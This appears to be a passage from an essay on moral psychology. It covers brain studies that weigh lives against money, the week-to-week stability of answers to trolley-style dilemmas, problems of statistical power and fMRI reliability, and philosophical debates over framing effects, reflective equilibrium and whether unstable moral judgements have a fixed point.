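To weigh moral harm against money, the brain presumably has to value both on one scale. Many people feel that a human life has no price, and Ugazio and colleagues tested whether the brain values lives and money in the same areas. They scanned 25 students in Zurich during two tasks with the same structure. In the financial task, the students chose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs after a delay of 1 to 180 days. In the moral task, they decided whether to switch off a coma patient's life support and use his organs to save up to ten other people. The patient's past ranged from no criminal record to serial murder.

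For the moral task, they replaced money and delay in the discounting formula with lives and deservingness:

V = H/(1 + KD).

V is the value of sacrificing the patient, H is the number of people saved, D is how much the patient deserves to be spared and K is how much the person cares about that. With K at 0.1, saving ten people is worth 10 if the patient deserves nothing (D = 0) but only 1.7 if D is 50. (The published description has D rising with the wrongness of the patient's crimes, which would make a serial killer the *last* person to be sacrificed. The scale presumably ran the other way in the analysis.)

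The formula fitted both sets of choices very well, but the same curve can describe two different processes. The formula also assumes that saving ten people is worth twice as much as saving five. A news release from PNAS Nexus describes an experiment by Woo-Young Ahn and colleagues in which 52 volunteers in South Korea decided who would have to put a hand in ice water. The volunteers seemed to care more about the worst-off person than about the total discomfort, and a formula based on totals would not capture that.

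Students who discounted money steeply were no more likely to discount lives steeply (r = −0.05). Ugazio and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of valuation may therefore be independent. With 25 people, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.44 to 0.35.

Brain activity also differed between the two tasks. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of the delayed money and tracked money more strongly than lives. The right temporoparietal junction, the right dlPFC and the posterior cingulate cortex were more active when the case for sparing the patient was stronger, and tracked lives more strongly than money. But the areas that tracked the value of saving the larger group, such as the anterior cingulate and the insula, did not respond significantly more to lives than to money.

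These findings don't show that the temporoparietal junction is specialised for moral values. Judging what a criminal deserves requires thinking about a person, unlike judging a delay of 90 days, and Ugazio and colleagues accept that their design can't show which difference between the tasks was responsible for their result. The area also matters for decisions with no moral content. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* links it to waiting for a larger reward by focusing on the future. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, activity in both the temporoparietal junction and the vmPFC rose with the value of ordinary delayed and risky payments. The paper places the temporoparietal activity on the right, although its coordinates have the minus sign that usually marks the left.

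The vmPFC is also involved when people weigh profit against doing wrong, as it was with tainted money. Ugazio's participants did not have to trade lives against money, but those in *Neural basis of corruption in power-holders*, a scanning study of bribery, faced a situation much like the one in Yun's story. Activity in the anterior insula was associated with the wrongness of colluding with a cheat, and activity in the right temporoparietal junction with the harm to a third party. Activity in the vmPFC tracked the value of the bribe with both of these taken into account. Together with Hutcherson's study of moral dilemmas, these results suggest that the brain evaluates wrongdoing and money partly in different regions and combines the evaluations when a choice requires it. If so, a larger bribe could change what a person does without changing how bad they think it is.

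## How large the shifts are and how stable people remain

Most of the experiments described so far compared the average answers of two groups, so they don't show how many people would change their own answers or whether the strictest people would still be the strictest afterwards. Researchers who disagree about the stability of moral judgement are sometimes measuring different things.

### Averages, rank order and reversals

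Suppose everyone has a score for how strongly they object to pushing the man off the footbridge. The scores follow a normal distribution, and people refuse to push if they score above the original median. A drug raises every score by 0.37 standard deviations, the size of the difference between testosterone and placebo in the trial by Brannon and colleagues. The share of people who refuse rises from 50% to about 64%. But the rank order stays the same, so the scores before and after correlate at 1. Only the 14% of people who started just below the median change their answer.

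Now suppose nobody takes the drug, but people's scores rise and fall from week to week, each for their own reasons, so that the scores in two different weeks correlate at 0.66. The average stays the same, and half the people refuse in both weeks. Yet about 27% give a different answer in the second week. (With the threshold at the median, a correlation of *r* puts a proportion arccos(*r*)/π of people on opposite sides of it.)

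| What happens | Shift in the average | Correlation between occasions | People who change their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves equally | 0.37 | 1.00 | 14% |
| Scores fluctuate without an overall shift | 0 | 0.66 | 27% |
| Both | 0.37 | 0.66 | 29% |

When both happen, 22% of people start refusing and 7% stop refusing. Only slightly more people change their answers on the drug than in an ordinary week, but the drug makes most of them change in the same direction.

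A difference of 14 percentage points between a group given the drug and a group given a placebo could mean that everyone's judgements shifted slightly or that many people's shifted in opposite directions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, raise this problem for research on framing (the wording or order of moral questions). They argue that comparing different people cannot accurately show how far framing changes judgements, so they tested the same people under different framings.

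### Asking the same people again

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave adults in Britain and the United States six sacrificial dilemmas in which one death would save five people, then repeated them six to eight days later. Participants rated whether the agent should act, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not). The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise. After exclusions, they had answers from both sessions for 288 people.

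About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, which the researchers call a reversal, and in another 11% it moved onto or off the midpoint. Reversals averaged 3.6 points, so most were more than slight shifts across the midpoint.

| Dilemma | Correlation between sessions | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.55 | 20% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 8% |
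| Shark | 0.62 | 16% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 16% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 10% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 12% |

The transplant dilemma had one of the lowest correlations and the fewest reversals, probably because nearly everyone objects to killing a patient for organs. When people's ratings are bunched at one end of the scale, small changes can reshuffle their order without moving anyone to the other side.

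The reversals were spread over many participants. Across the six dilemmas, 46% of participants reversed no answers, 33% reversed one and 16% reversed two. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing each answer, those figures would be about 40%, 40% and 16%, so some people seem to be steadier than others, but only slightly.

To test whether people had good reasons for changing their answers, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third session and analysed answers from 241 of them. About 16% said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse an answer.

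The researchers also argue that a change made for a reason should last. They found that people who had reversed an answer between the first two sessions had nearly five times the odds of reversing it by the third as people who had not, and they concluded that the changes did not generally persist. But only 12% of all answers reversed between the second and third sessions. Combined with the odds ratio, this suggests that only about a third of the people who had reversed an answer returned to their original one. The self-reports are therefore better evidence than the later reversals that few changes came from reasoning, though people don't always know why they changed their minds.

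Helzer and colleagues (2017) had earlier asked people to answer yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. People's average answers correlated at 0.66 between the sessions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found an overall correlation of 0.66 and describe this as a replication, but theirs is the typical correlation for a *single* dilemma. Helzer's is for an average of five, which should be steadier because chance fluctuations partly cancel out. Perhaps the yes-or-no format lost enough information to offset that advantage. In further experiments, Helzer and colleagues varied the context in ways known to affect utilitarian answers, and people largely kept their positions relative to one another, much as they would with the imaginary drug that moves everyone equally.

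The CNI parameters, which combine answers to many dilemmas, can be even more stable. Gawronski and Ng report that Americans' scores over one month correlated at 0.81 for C (consequences) and 0.84 for N (norms), but only 0.41 for I (inaction).

The low figure for I may be mostly due to noisy measurement. Internal consistency, which measures how well the items in a test agree with one another, was only 0.53 for I in the first session and 0.37 in the second. With scores that noisy, even a perfectly stable preference would produce a correlation of only about √(0.53 × 0.37) = 0.44. This limit is rough, because the same calculation gives 0.71 for C and 0.76 for N, and the observed correlations exceed both. That can happen if people remember their answers or react to a particular scenario in the same way each time.

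These correlations limit how much ordinary changes in mood, hormones or other temporary influences could affect scores. If N correlates at 0.84 over a month, only about 16% of the variation in scores comes from things that differ between the two sessions, including measurement error. Together, those things would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 (the square root of 0.16), compared with 1 for people's scores. Brannon's testosterone effect on N was 0.46, so a real effect of that size is compatible with a stable ranking of people. A laboratory dose or an unusually bad day could also have a larger effect than anything in a typical month.

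Judgements about sacrificial dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks about general moral statements, and its retest correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* directly compared dilemmas with two moral questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports changes of 10–18% in answers to controversial questions about who should receive a kidney.

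If a researcher classified people as utilitarian or deontological from a single answer, about one in seven would get a different label a week later, so psychologists have good reason to use many dilemmas.

### Why small studies exaggerate

Klenk (2021), in *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, combined results from 53 articles on factors that affect people's answers to moral dilemmas. After he removed outliers, the average effect was 0.36 standard deviations. The table shows some of the factors, and a minus sign means fewer utilitarian answers.

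| Factor | Effect | Studies | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serotonin | −1.79 | 1 | 24 |
| Personal force | −1.27 | 4 | 663 |
| Disgust | +0.63 | 1 | 48 |
| Stress | −0.41 | 2 | 115 |
| Positive mood | +0.39 | 5 | 604 |
| Testosterone | +0.35 | 1 | 19 |
| Cognitive load (a second task) | −0.34 | 6 | 1,218 |
| Sadness | −0.21 | 2 | 239 |

These figures are hard to trust. The serotonin effect is very large, but it comes from only 24 people. The testosterone effect comes from 19 people and points towards more utilitarian answers, while Brannon's trial of 200 people found fewer. Most of the effects in the review also appeared only in some dilemmas, usually personal ones, so they may be chance findings, as the finger-length results may be.

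Results from small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect, but in Klenk's data they leaned significantly to one side. He acknowledges that publication bias could be the cause.

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. Low power obviously leads researchers to miss real effects, but it also distorts the effects they do find. Suppose a mood changes judgement by 0.2 standard deviations, and many laboratories compare two groups of the same size. These are approximate results:

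| People in each group | Chance of a significant result | Average size of the significant results | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0.77 | 5% |
| 100 | 29% | 0.37 | 0.1% |
| 400 | 81% | 0.22 | Almost none |

Like the small disgust experiments, small hormone studies can reach significance only if they greatly overestimate the effect. Chance can also push a result far enough in the wrong direction to be significant. If the true effect is 0.1, this accounts for almost one in five significant results from studies with 20 people in each group. This could be why small hormone studies so often contradict each other, and it makes elaborate explanations of the contradictions premature.

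Even 100 people per group is a small sample. If the true effect were 0.2, the statistically significant results from trials of that size would average 0.37, the same as the effect Brannon and colleagues found. This doesn't show that their estimate is inflated, because they preregistered the trial, which makes it more likely that they would have published a null result. When results are published whether or not they are significant, an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

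Unpublished null results are much of the reason the size of these shifts is hard to judge. In their editorial *Moral judgement and decision-making*, Hertz, Jia and Francis (2023) note that journals are less likely to publish null results and researchers are less likely to submit them. They describe several preregistered studies that found no support for plausible predictions. In one, refusing a small bribe did not make people more likely to take a larger one later, although the theory of moral licensing predicts that it would.

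Selecting for significant results can change the conclusion drawn from a whole literature. Klenk, who catalogued factors reported to have a significant influence, estimated the effects of time pressure and a second task at about a third of a standard deviation. Rehren's *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (2024), the much larger meta-analysis mentioned earlier, found no significant average effect of such manipulations.

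### How reliable the brain measures are

Many researchers hope to use brain activity to explain why one person judges differently from another. This works only if a person whose amygdala responds strongly today also shows a strong response next month. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) pooled 90 experiments with 1,008 participants and found an average intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.397. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* quotes guidelines that rate an ICC below 0.4 as poor and 0.75 or more as excellent. Elliott and colleagues concluded that common task-based fMRI measures are not currently suitable for research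 on individual differences.

This does not invalidate group comparisons such as Greene's, because an effect that everyone shares can be easy to detect even when differences between people are hard to measure. Suppose a task raises activity in a region by 10 units on average, lasting differences between people have a variance of 4, and each scan adds noise with a variance of 6. The ICC is then 4/(4 + 6) = 0.40, so a single scan is a poor way to rank people. But the standard deviation of the scores is only about 3.2 units, so more than 99% of scans will show an increase.

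Noise also weakens correlations between brain measures and behaviour, as it probably did with Horne and Powell's emotion ratings. If a brain measure has a reliability of 0.40 and a moral judgement has one of 0.66, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as about 0.15. Detecting a correlation that small reliably would take roughly 350 people, and most of the scanning studies described here had fewer than 60. A strong correlation between brain activity and moral answers in a study of that size is probably partly due to chance.

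Some brain measures are more reliable than the average, though still less reliable than behaviour. According to *The YOUth cohort study*, performance on a task that required people to hold back a response had an ICC of 0.85, while brain activity during the same task had ICCs of 0.44 and 0.52. Brain activity during an emotion task had slightly higher ICCs (0.54 and 0.64). A longer task may not solve the problem. *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* reports that Elliott's group found no significant influence of task length, task type or the interval between scans on reliability.

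Results can also depend on who analyses the data. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses about areas such as the vmPFC and the amygdala. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant result. The teams' maps of brain activity were often quite similar even when their conclusions differed, so the disagreement was partly about where to set thresholds and how to define a region. Pooling the maps gave more consistent results than the teams' yes-or-no answers did.

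Nobody has done the same with the moral dilemma studies, but ERP researchers have comparable freedom in choosing filters, a reference electrode, a baseline, time windows and groups of electrodes. Several options are usually defensible for each. Steven Luck and Nicholas Gaspelin (2017) point out that the standard statistical analysis also adds to the risk of false positives. If a study compares two moods and two types of dilemma, and measures responses at the left and right of the head and at the front and back, the analysis has four factors and tests 15 separate effects and interactions. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one is significant even if none of them is real is about 54%.

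Small samples make this worse. When 17 people take part in both conditions, as in some of the ERP studies described earlier, the average difference between conditions must be at least half the standard deviation of that difference across people to reach significance. With the 66 people in Cenka's study of intentional harm, a quarter of the standard deviation is enough. Adding participants doesn't help much if each person contributes very little data, as in the ERP study that averaged three trials per condition.

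### Which influences have the best evidence

Emotional engagement comes first, partly because it covers two claims. The first, that people feel worse about some sacrifices than others and judge them differently, is about as secure as anything in this field. The multi-country study *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* tested this kind of difference far outside the usual student samples, and Klenk puts the effect of personal force at more than a standard deviation. The second claim, that the feeling changes the judgement, has weaker support. Studies of vmPFC patients and drug trials suggest that it does, but they are small, and Horne and Powell found that anger and disgust explained very little of the difference between personal and impersonal cases. The large effect of personal force therefore can't be taken as the effect of emotion.

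In randomized experiments at several laboratories, amusement or happiness made people more willing to break a moral rule. The effect is probably smaller than the published average of 0.39. Elevation, which is also a pleasant feeling, had the opposite effect. The large replications are good evidence that disgust has little or no effect.

The evidence for hormones ranks third, just behind the evidence for mood. Brannon's preregistered, double-blind testosterone trial is better than any single mood experiment, but nobody has repeated it at that scale, and people with naturally high testosterone showed the reverse pattern. Results conflict on whether oxytocin affects men and women in the same way, and on the direction of cortisol's effect. One more large testosterone trial with the same result would move hormones above mood.

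The evidence on reward timing is the weakest. It comes mainly from the single-story experiment about the prosecutor's son, and that experiment's published statistics are inconsistent with each other. Larger replications did not support the related claim about distant wrongs. There is better evidence that the size of a reward and who receives it affect what people choose, but we can infer little from that about what they judge to be wrong.

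This ranking reflects the strength of the evidence for each effect, not the size of the effect. For example, a well-timed bribe may well change more behaviour than a cheerful song.

### Hypothetical dilemmas and real conduct

These shifts might matter little if answers to imaginary dilemmas are unrelated to how people behave. Vives and Caspar (2025), in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts*, argue that models built on written scenarios poorly predict people's own moral decisions. Participants usually answer alone, at a screen, with nothing at stake, and most come from Western, educated populations.

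Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict what they do in a real one. Participants faced two cages and a machine that was apparently about to give five mice in one cage a painful but harmless shock. They could press a button to shock a single mouse in the other cage instead. No mouse received a shock. In the real situation, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of people who only imagined it. Participants' answers to a set of traditional dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed it.

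Making a dilemma more realistic does not necessarily change people's answers. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, compared two versions of a dilemma and found that setting it in the pandemic did not produce more utilitarian answers. Both versions were still hypothetical, so this result cannot settle the question raised by Bostyn's experiment.

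The best reply is that a moral judgement is not a prediction of one's own behaviour. People judge acts they will never have to perform when they sit on a jury, vote on euthanasia or decide whether to forgive a friend, and a written case is much like those situations. It also keeps the facts the same, so if someone gives a different answer next week, the researcher knows the case has not changed. On this view, the mouse experiment shows that dilemmas are a bad test of conduct and should not be used as one.

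That reply supports using the dilemmas to measure judgement, but not the exact amount of instability they show. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that some of the reversals they found may be measurement error, perhaps because people do not take odd stories seriously. Someone deciding about a real patient might think harder and be more consistent. But real conduct can also depend heavily on the situation. Vives and Caspar describe a French television version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which 81% of participants gave what they believed was the maximum electric shock when the presenter stayed on stage, and 25% did when the presenter left.

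## Whether unstable judgements can have a fixed point

Someone whose moral judgements vary from week to week may still have a view she would settle on if she thought for long enough. A fixed point of values is a set of values that further reflection would leave unchanged. The term comes from mathematics, where a fixed point of a procedure is a number that the procedure leaves unchanged. If the procedure is "halve the number and add 3", the fixed point is 6, and repeating the procedure starting from any other number brings you closer and closer to 6.

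Suppose a woman who is going to speak at her uncle's funeral wonders whether it would be wrong to tell a story that makes him look foolish. When she is calm, she judges that it would be wrong, but after an evening of watching comedy, she judges that it would be permissible. One of these answers may misrepresent her settled view, or she may have no settled view.

### Reflection that settles without removing the mood

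Let *J* be her current judgement, on a scale from −10 (clearly wrong) to 10 (clearly permissible), and suppose that each round of reflection changes it as follows:

J(next) = J + a(θ + bs − J).

Here θ is her settled view, *s* is her state while she reflects, *b* is how strongly that state influences her, and *a* is the share of the remaining distance that she covers in each round. This is an illustration, not a model fitted to data. Let θ be −2, *b* be 3 and *a* be 0.5, and let *s* be 0 when she is calm and 1 when she is amused. If she starts at −6, her judgement develops like this:

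| Rounds of reflection | Calm throughout | Amused throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| 2 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −2.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 | −2.00 | 0.99 |

Each round halves the distance between her judgement and θ + bs, which is −2 if she is calm and 1 if she is amused. Her judgement settles in both columns. The amused woman would notice that further thought no longer changed her mind, and she might reasonably conclude that she had finished thinking. But her mood still affects the result, so convergence alone does not show that her judgement is independent of it. Agreement between people doesn't show this either, because if several people reflect in the same mood, that mood still affects their judgements even after their different starting opinions have stopped mattering.

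Reflecting in many different moods helps to average out their effects. Suppose her mood changes at random between rounds and is as likely to be gloomy (*s* = −1) as amused (*s* = 1). Her judgement then keeps moving around −2, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 if *a* is 0.5 and 0.7 if *a* is 0.1. Someone who revises her views slowly is therefore less affected by any one mood. But averaging removes only temporary influences, so the effect of lifelong cheerfulness would remain.

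We also can't tell from her answers which state is neutral. If we count amusement as 0 and calm as −1, and set θ at 1, every number in the table stays the same. Amusement may distort her real view that the story is wrong, or solemnity may distort her real view that it is harmless. To decide, she needs some idea of which state is better for thinking about funerals.

### Reflective equilibrium and ideal observers

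John Rawls gave the best-known account of how reflection might reach a stable end in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You start with judgements about particular cases and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until your principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium.

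Rawls excluded from the process judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. This would rule out many judgements made under stress or with a reward close by. He did not mention amusement, but he excluded judgements made in fear because people judge badly when frightened, and the same reason might apply to amusement.

If the woman sets aside her answer from the comedy evening, she starts from the judgement that telling the story would be wrong. She might explain it with the principle that one should not mock people who cannot answer back. Then she remembers other funerals where the speaker teased the dead person and nobody minded. She could narrow the principle to stories that would make the mourners think less of the dead person, and decide that this story would not do that. She would then judge the story permissible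 while calm. Rawls accepted that new arguments could upset an equilibrium, so even this answer is a fixed point only relative to what she has considered so far.

Ideal-observer theory instead appeals to the judgements of someone who has no need to revise them. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, is consistent, has no personal stake and feels no jealousy or hatred towards particular people, but is otherwise a normal human being. The observer would know whether the widow will laugh or leave the room. Firth's conditions rule out a grudge against the uncle, but they do not clearly rule out general cheerfulness. Richard Brandt's version in *Ethical Theory* (1959) comes closer to ruling it out, because it also requires a normal state of mind.

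Brandt doubted that Firth's conditions would produce a single answer. Two observers could know all the same facts and be equally impartial, yet react differently because they grew up in different cultures. One might find the story disrespectful and the other affectionate. In the equation, each would have a different θ, and reflection would bring them to different fixed points.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts vividly to mind. A desire counts as rational if it survives this process. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what a powerful AI system should aim at, similarly relies on what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. Repetition has the weakness shown in the table. If the woman pictures the funeral only on evenings when she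 has been watching comedy, her wish to tell the story may survive because of the comedy.

Real reflection may also be much less effective than ideal reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers, who should be more practised than most people at thinking about such cases. The wording and order of the scenarios influenced the philosophers as much as they influenced other academics, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues were no less affected. Making participants wait briefly and encouraging them to think of other ways to describe the case did not help either, though a short delay is a weaker test of reflection than years of professional study.

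### The argument from framing effects

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) argues that framing effects give people reason to distrust their moral intuitions. More people approve of diverting the trolley when it is described as saving five people than when it is described as killing one. The facts are the same, so someone who would answer differently to the two descriptions must be wrong once. If this happens in many circumstances, intuitions are unreliable in those circumstances, and anyone who ought to know this needs independent support before relying on them. If mood shifts judgements as wording does, the woman should trust neither of her answers about the funeral until she has an argument for one of them.

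Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that it matters how often framing determines the answer. In one experiment, participants judged a man who lied about a defect in the car he was selling, in one version to a stranger and in another to a friend. Among those who read the stranger version first, 88% judged it worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined the answer for 22% of people, and that the other 78% would have answered the same either way.

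Across the 30 significant effects she collected, an average of 80% of people would have kept their answer. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unacceptable risk of error was 45%, so she concludes that he has not shown these intuitions to be unreliable. She also expects framing to matter less in everyday questions, because trolley cases are strange and people hold no strong opinions about them. The average effect may be smaller still. McDonald et al. (2021) conducted a meta-analysis of experiments that described options by either their good or their bad outcomes. They found an effect of 0.50 standard deviations between groups, which fell to 0.22 after correction for publication bias. If opinion is evenly divided initially, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations changes the answers of only about 9% of people.

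However, Demaree-Cotton's percentages are minimums, because they are accurate only if nobody moves against the trend. The group results in the car experiment would be the same if 34% of people changed their answer in one direction and 12% in the other, for a total of 46%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who tested the same people under both framings, concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

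Several influences may also act at the same time. If five independent influences each had a 20% chance of determining an answer, the chance that at least one did would be 67%. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry herself and notes that nobody had studied how such effects combine.

Stability is also different from accuracy. If 20% of people change their answer with the framing, and both framings are equally common, those people will be wrong half the time, so the overall error rate will be at least 10%. It could be much higher, because the 80% who never change their answer could all be wrong. For example, people who believed slavery was acceptable might have said so however the question was worded.

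Joshua May accepts that wording should not affect moral judgement but argues that it usually has too little influence to matter. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, point out that an argument against a whole class of moral beliefs has to show both that the beliefs rest mainly on some process and that this process is a bad guide to right and wrong. They claim that such arguments usually fail to show one or the other. Framing is clearly a bad guide, but in most of the studies Sinnott-Armstrong cites, it did not move the average answer from one side of the scale to the other. Automatic emotional reactions have more influence, but it is much less clear that they are a bad guide.

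McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), including Sinnott-Armstrong, replied to May in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* They dispute May's estimates of how often framing changes people's judgements, and argue that the effects would be a problem even if he were right. The woman knows that her own answer changed, so she can accept that four out of five intuitions are stable and still have no reason to trust this one.

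### Singer, Greene and the brain data

Peter Singer and Joshua Greene proposed a more selective argument, which targets deontological intuitions but not utilitarian ones. They took Greene's early dual-process findings to show that people refuse to push the man off the footbridge because they react emotionally to close-up violence. Singer asked why it should matter morally whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only two hundred years ago. If it doesn't, people are reacting to something morally irrelevant and should disregard the reaction.

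Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, answers that the brain data contribute nothing to this argument. The argument needs one premise about what triggers deontological intuitions and another about whether that trigger is morally relevant, and a brain scan cannot establish the second. Given both premises, the argument's strength does not depend on whether the intuitions are emotional, which part of the brain produces them or how they evolved.

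Berker also doubts the first premise. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, a trolley is heading for five people sitting on a giant revolving tray. You can push the tray to swing them out of the way, but it will then hit and kill a bystander. This is direct bodily harm to a particular person, yet Kamm judges that you may push. Closeness alone therefore cannot explain why people object to pushing the man off the footbridge, and whatever does explain it may be morally relevant. Someone who rejects utilitarianism can also reply that utilitarian intuitions have their own fault, because they ignore the difference between one person's life and another's.

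Berker argues that without a premise about moral relevance, only bad arguments remain. The first rests on the disputed assumption that emotion is less trustworthy than reasoning. The second is that emotional reactions are rough shortcuts that often go wrong, but knowing that a shortcut goes wrong requires knowing the right answers, and in ethics people disagree about those. The third is that deontological intuitions evolved in conditions that no longer exist, but utilitarian intuitions are also products of evolution. The objection to the second argument is also a problem for Greene's later version. As Kumar and May describe it, Greene holds that automatic reactions evolved for life in small groups and mislead people about unfamiliar modern problems. To show that they mislead, he would have to say what the right answers to those problems are.

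Singer also thinks that unreliable intuitions discredit reflective equilibrium, since Rawls's method starts from intuitions. But Berker cites Folke Tersman's reply that someone seeking equilibrium can take evidence of unreliability into account along with everything else. If the woman learns that comedy makes people more permissive, she can give her evening judgement less weight.

Berker's argument is convincing when applied to brain scans. If a scanner showed more activity in the woman's ventral striatum after the comedy, she would learn nothing about whether the story was cruel. But psychology is still useful, because people often don't know what influences them. Kumar and May give the example of unconscious racial bias in judgements of guilt. Almost everybody already agrees that race is irrelevant to guilt, but they lack evidence that it affects their own verdicts. Berker himself allows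 that neuroscience could provide hints about which features of a case people are responding to.

### What an emotion might reveal

Sentimentalists such as David Hume and Adam Smith hold that moral judgement depends on feeling. On one version of this view, which Berker says has a long tradition, emotions help people notice what matters morally, much as fear can alert someone to danger before she has worked out what is wrong. Berker also points out that some of Greene's own evidence fits his argument poorly. Patients with vmPFC damage give more utilitarian answers, as Greene predicted, but many of them make disastrous decisions in their own lives, so they are not obvious models of good judgement.

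A sentimentalist would want to know what amused the woman. If it was the story itself (integral emotion), her amusement may have helped her notice that the story was affectionate and that her uncle would have laughed, which she may have missed when she was calm and solemn. If it was the comedian and the feeling lingered (incidental emotion), she learns nothing about her uncle from it. It is harder to imagine what amusement could help someone notice about pushing a man off a footbridge.

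Even an integral emotion can mislead. The story may be very funny and still hurt the widow, and amusement could make her pain easier to overlook. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson (2000) distinguish whether a joke is funny from whether it is wrong to laugh at it. Amusement is good evidence about the first but much weaker evidence about the second.

An incidental emotion, however, can lead to a well-founded judgement. Demaree-Cotton, in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, imagines an experimenter who makes her angry before she reads about somebody's conduct. The anger makes the topic feel important, so she thinks carefully about who suffered and whether it was unjust, and concludes the person acted wrongly. In a cheerful mood, she would have daydreamed and carelessly decided the conduct was fine. Her answer depends on an irrelevant mood, yet the angry judgement is justified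 because she reached it by considering good reasons.

By the same reasoning, the comedy might have reminded the woman that her uncle used to tell this story himself at parties, or it might just have made everything seem less serious. She would give the same answer in either case, but only the memory would give her a good reason for it. Both would appear as an effect of *s* in the equation, and researchers who record only the mood and the answer cannot tell which one occurred.

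### Whether there is an answer before the question

All the accounts so far allow that the woman may have a view that her moods might reveal or distort. Some psychologists think that people often have no such view, and construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. On this account, neither of her answers distorts a settled view.

The best evidence for constructed preferences comes from reversals, in which people rank the same options differently depending on how they have to respond. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports such reversals in six studies with 719 participants in total. The studies compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they evaluated the acts separately, but rated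 the indirect killing as worse when they evaluated them side by side. Participants' answers also favoured the direct killing more often in a matching task, which asks for the number that would make two options equal, than when they chose between the acts or rated them.

Separate ratings can mislead when different people give them. In an experiment by Michael Birnbaum (1999), one group rated the number 9 as larger than another group rated 221, probably because each number brought different comparisons to mind. This result doesn't show that people are unsure which number is larger. But Landy and colleagues also found their reversals when the same people did both tasks, which makes it less likely that the reversals can be explained this way.

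People might also learn something from a side-by-side comparison. It is hard to say whether saving eight people is a lot until you see an alternative that saves two. If the comparison makes the numbers easier to appreciate, the joint judgement may be the better informed one, and a person could reach it by reflection and keep it, which would be compatible with a fixed point.

Landy and colleagues claim only that people construct moral judgements "at least sometimes". The stronger view that nothing stable underlies these judgements does not fit the high correlations between people's scores a month apart. People bring lasting concerns about harm, rules and consequences to each new question. They may still have no fixed way of trading these off, so their answers to hard cases change even though their general concerns stay the same. The woman may always have cared about both kindness and honesty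 at funerals without deciding which matters more.

### Learning, irrelevant causes and indecision

Her change of answer could therefore have three explanations. She may have learned something relevant, such as that her uncle used to tell the story himself. Something irrelevant may have influenced her, such as good humour left over from the comedy. Or she may be undecided, so that almost anything could sway her.

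Suppose researchers could ask her ten times in each state without her remembering her earlier answers. The table shows how often she might say that the action in the story is permissible.

| Explanation | Calm | Amused | Calm again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Irrelevant cause | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Indecision | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the equation, learning changes θ, while an irrelevant cause changes only bs. With indecision, θ is close to zero or does not exist, and small fluctuations determine the answer. Real cases will often be mixed. If θ is −0.2, slight amusement is enough to change her answer, but if it is −8, even strong amusement would not change it.

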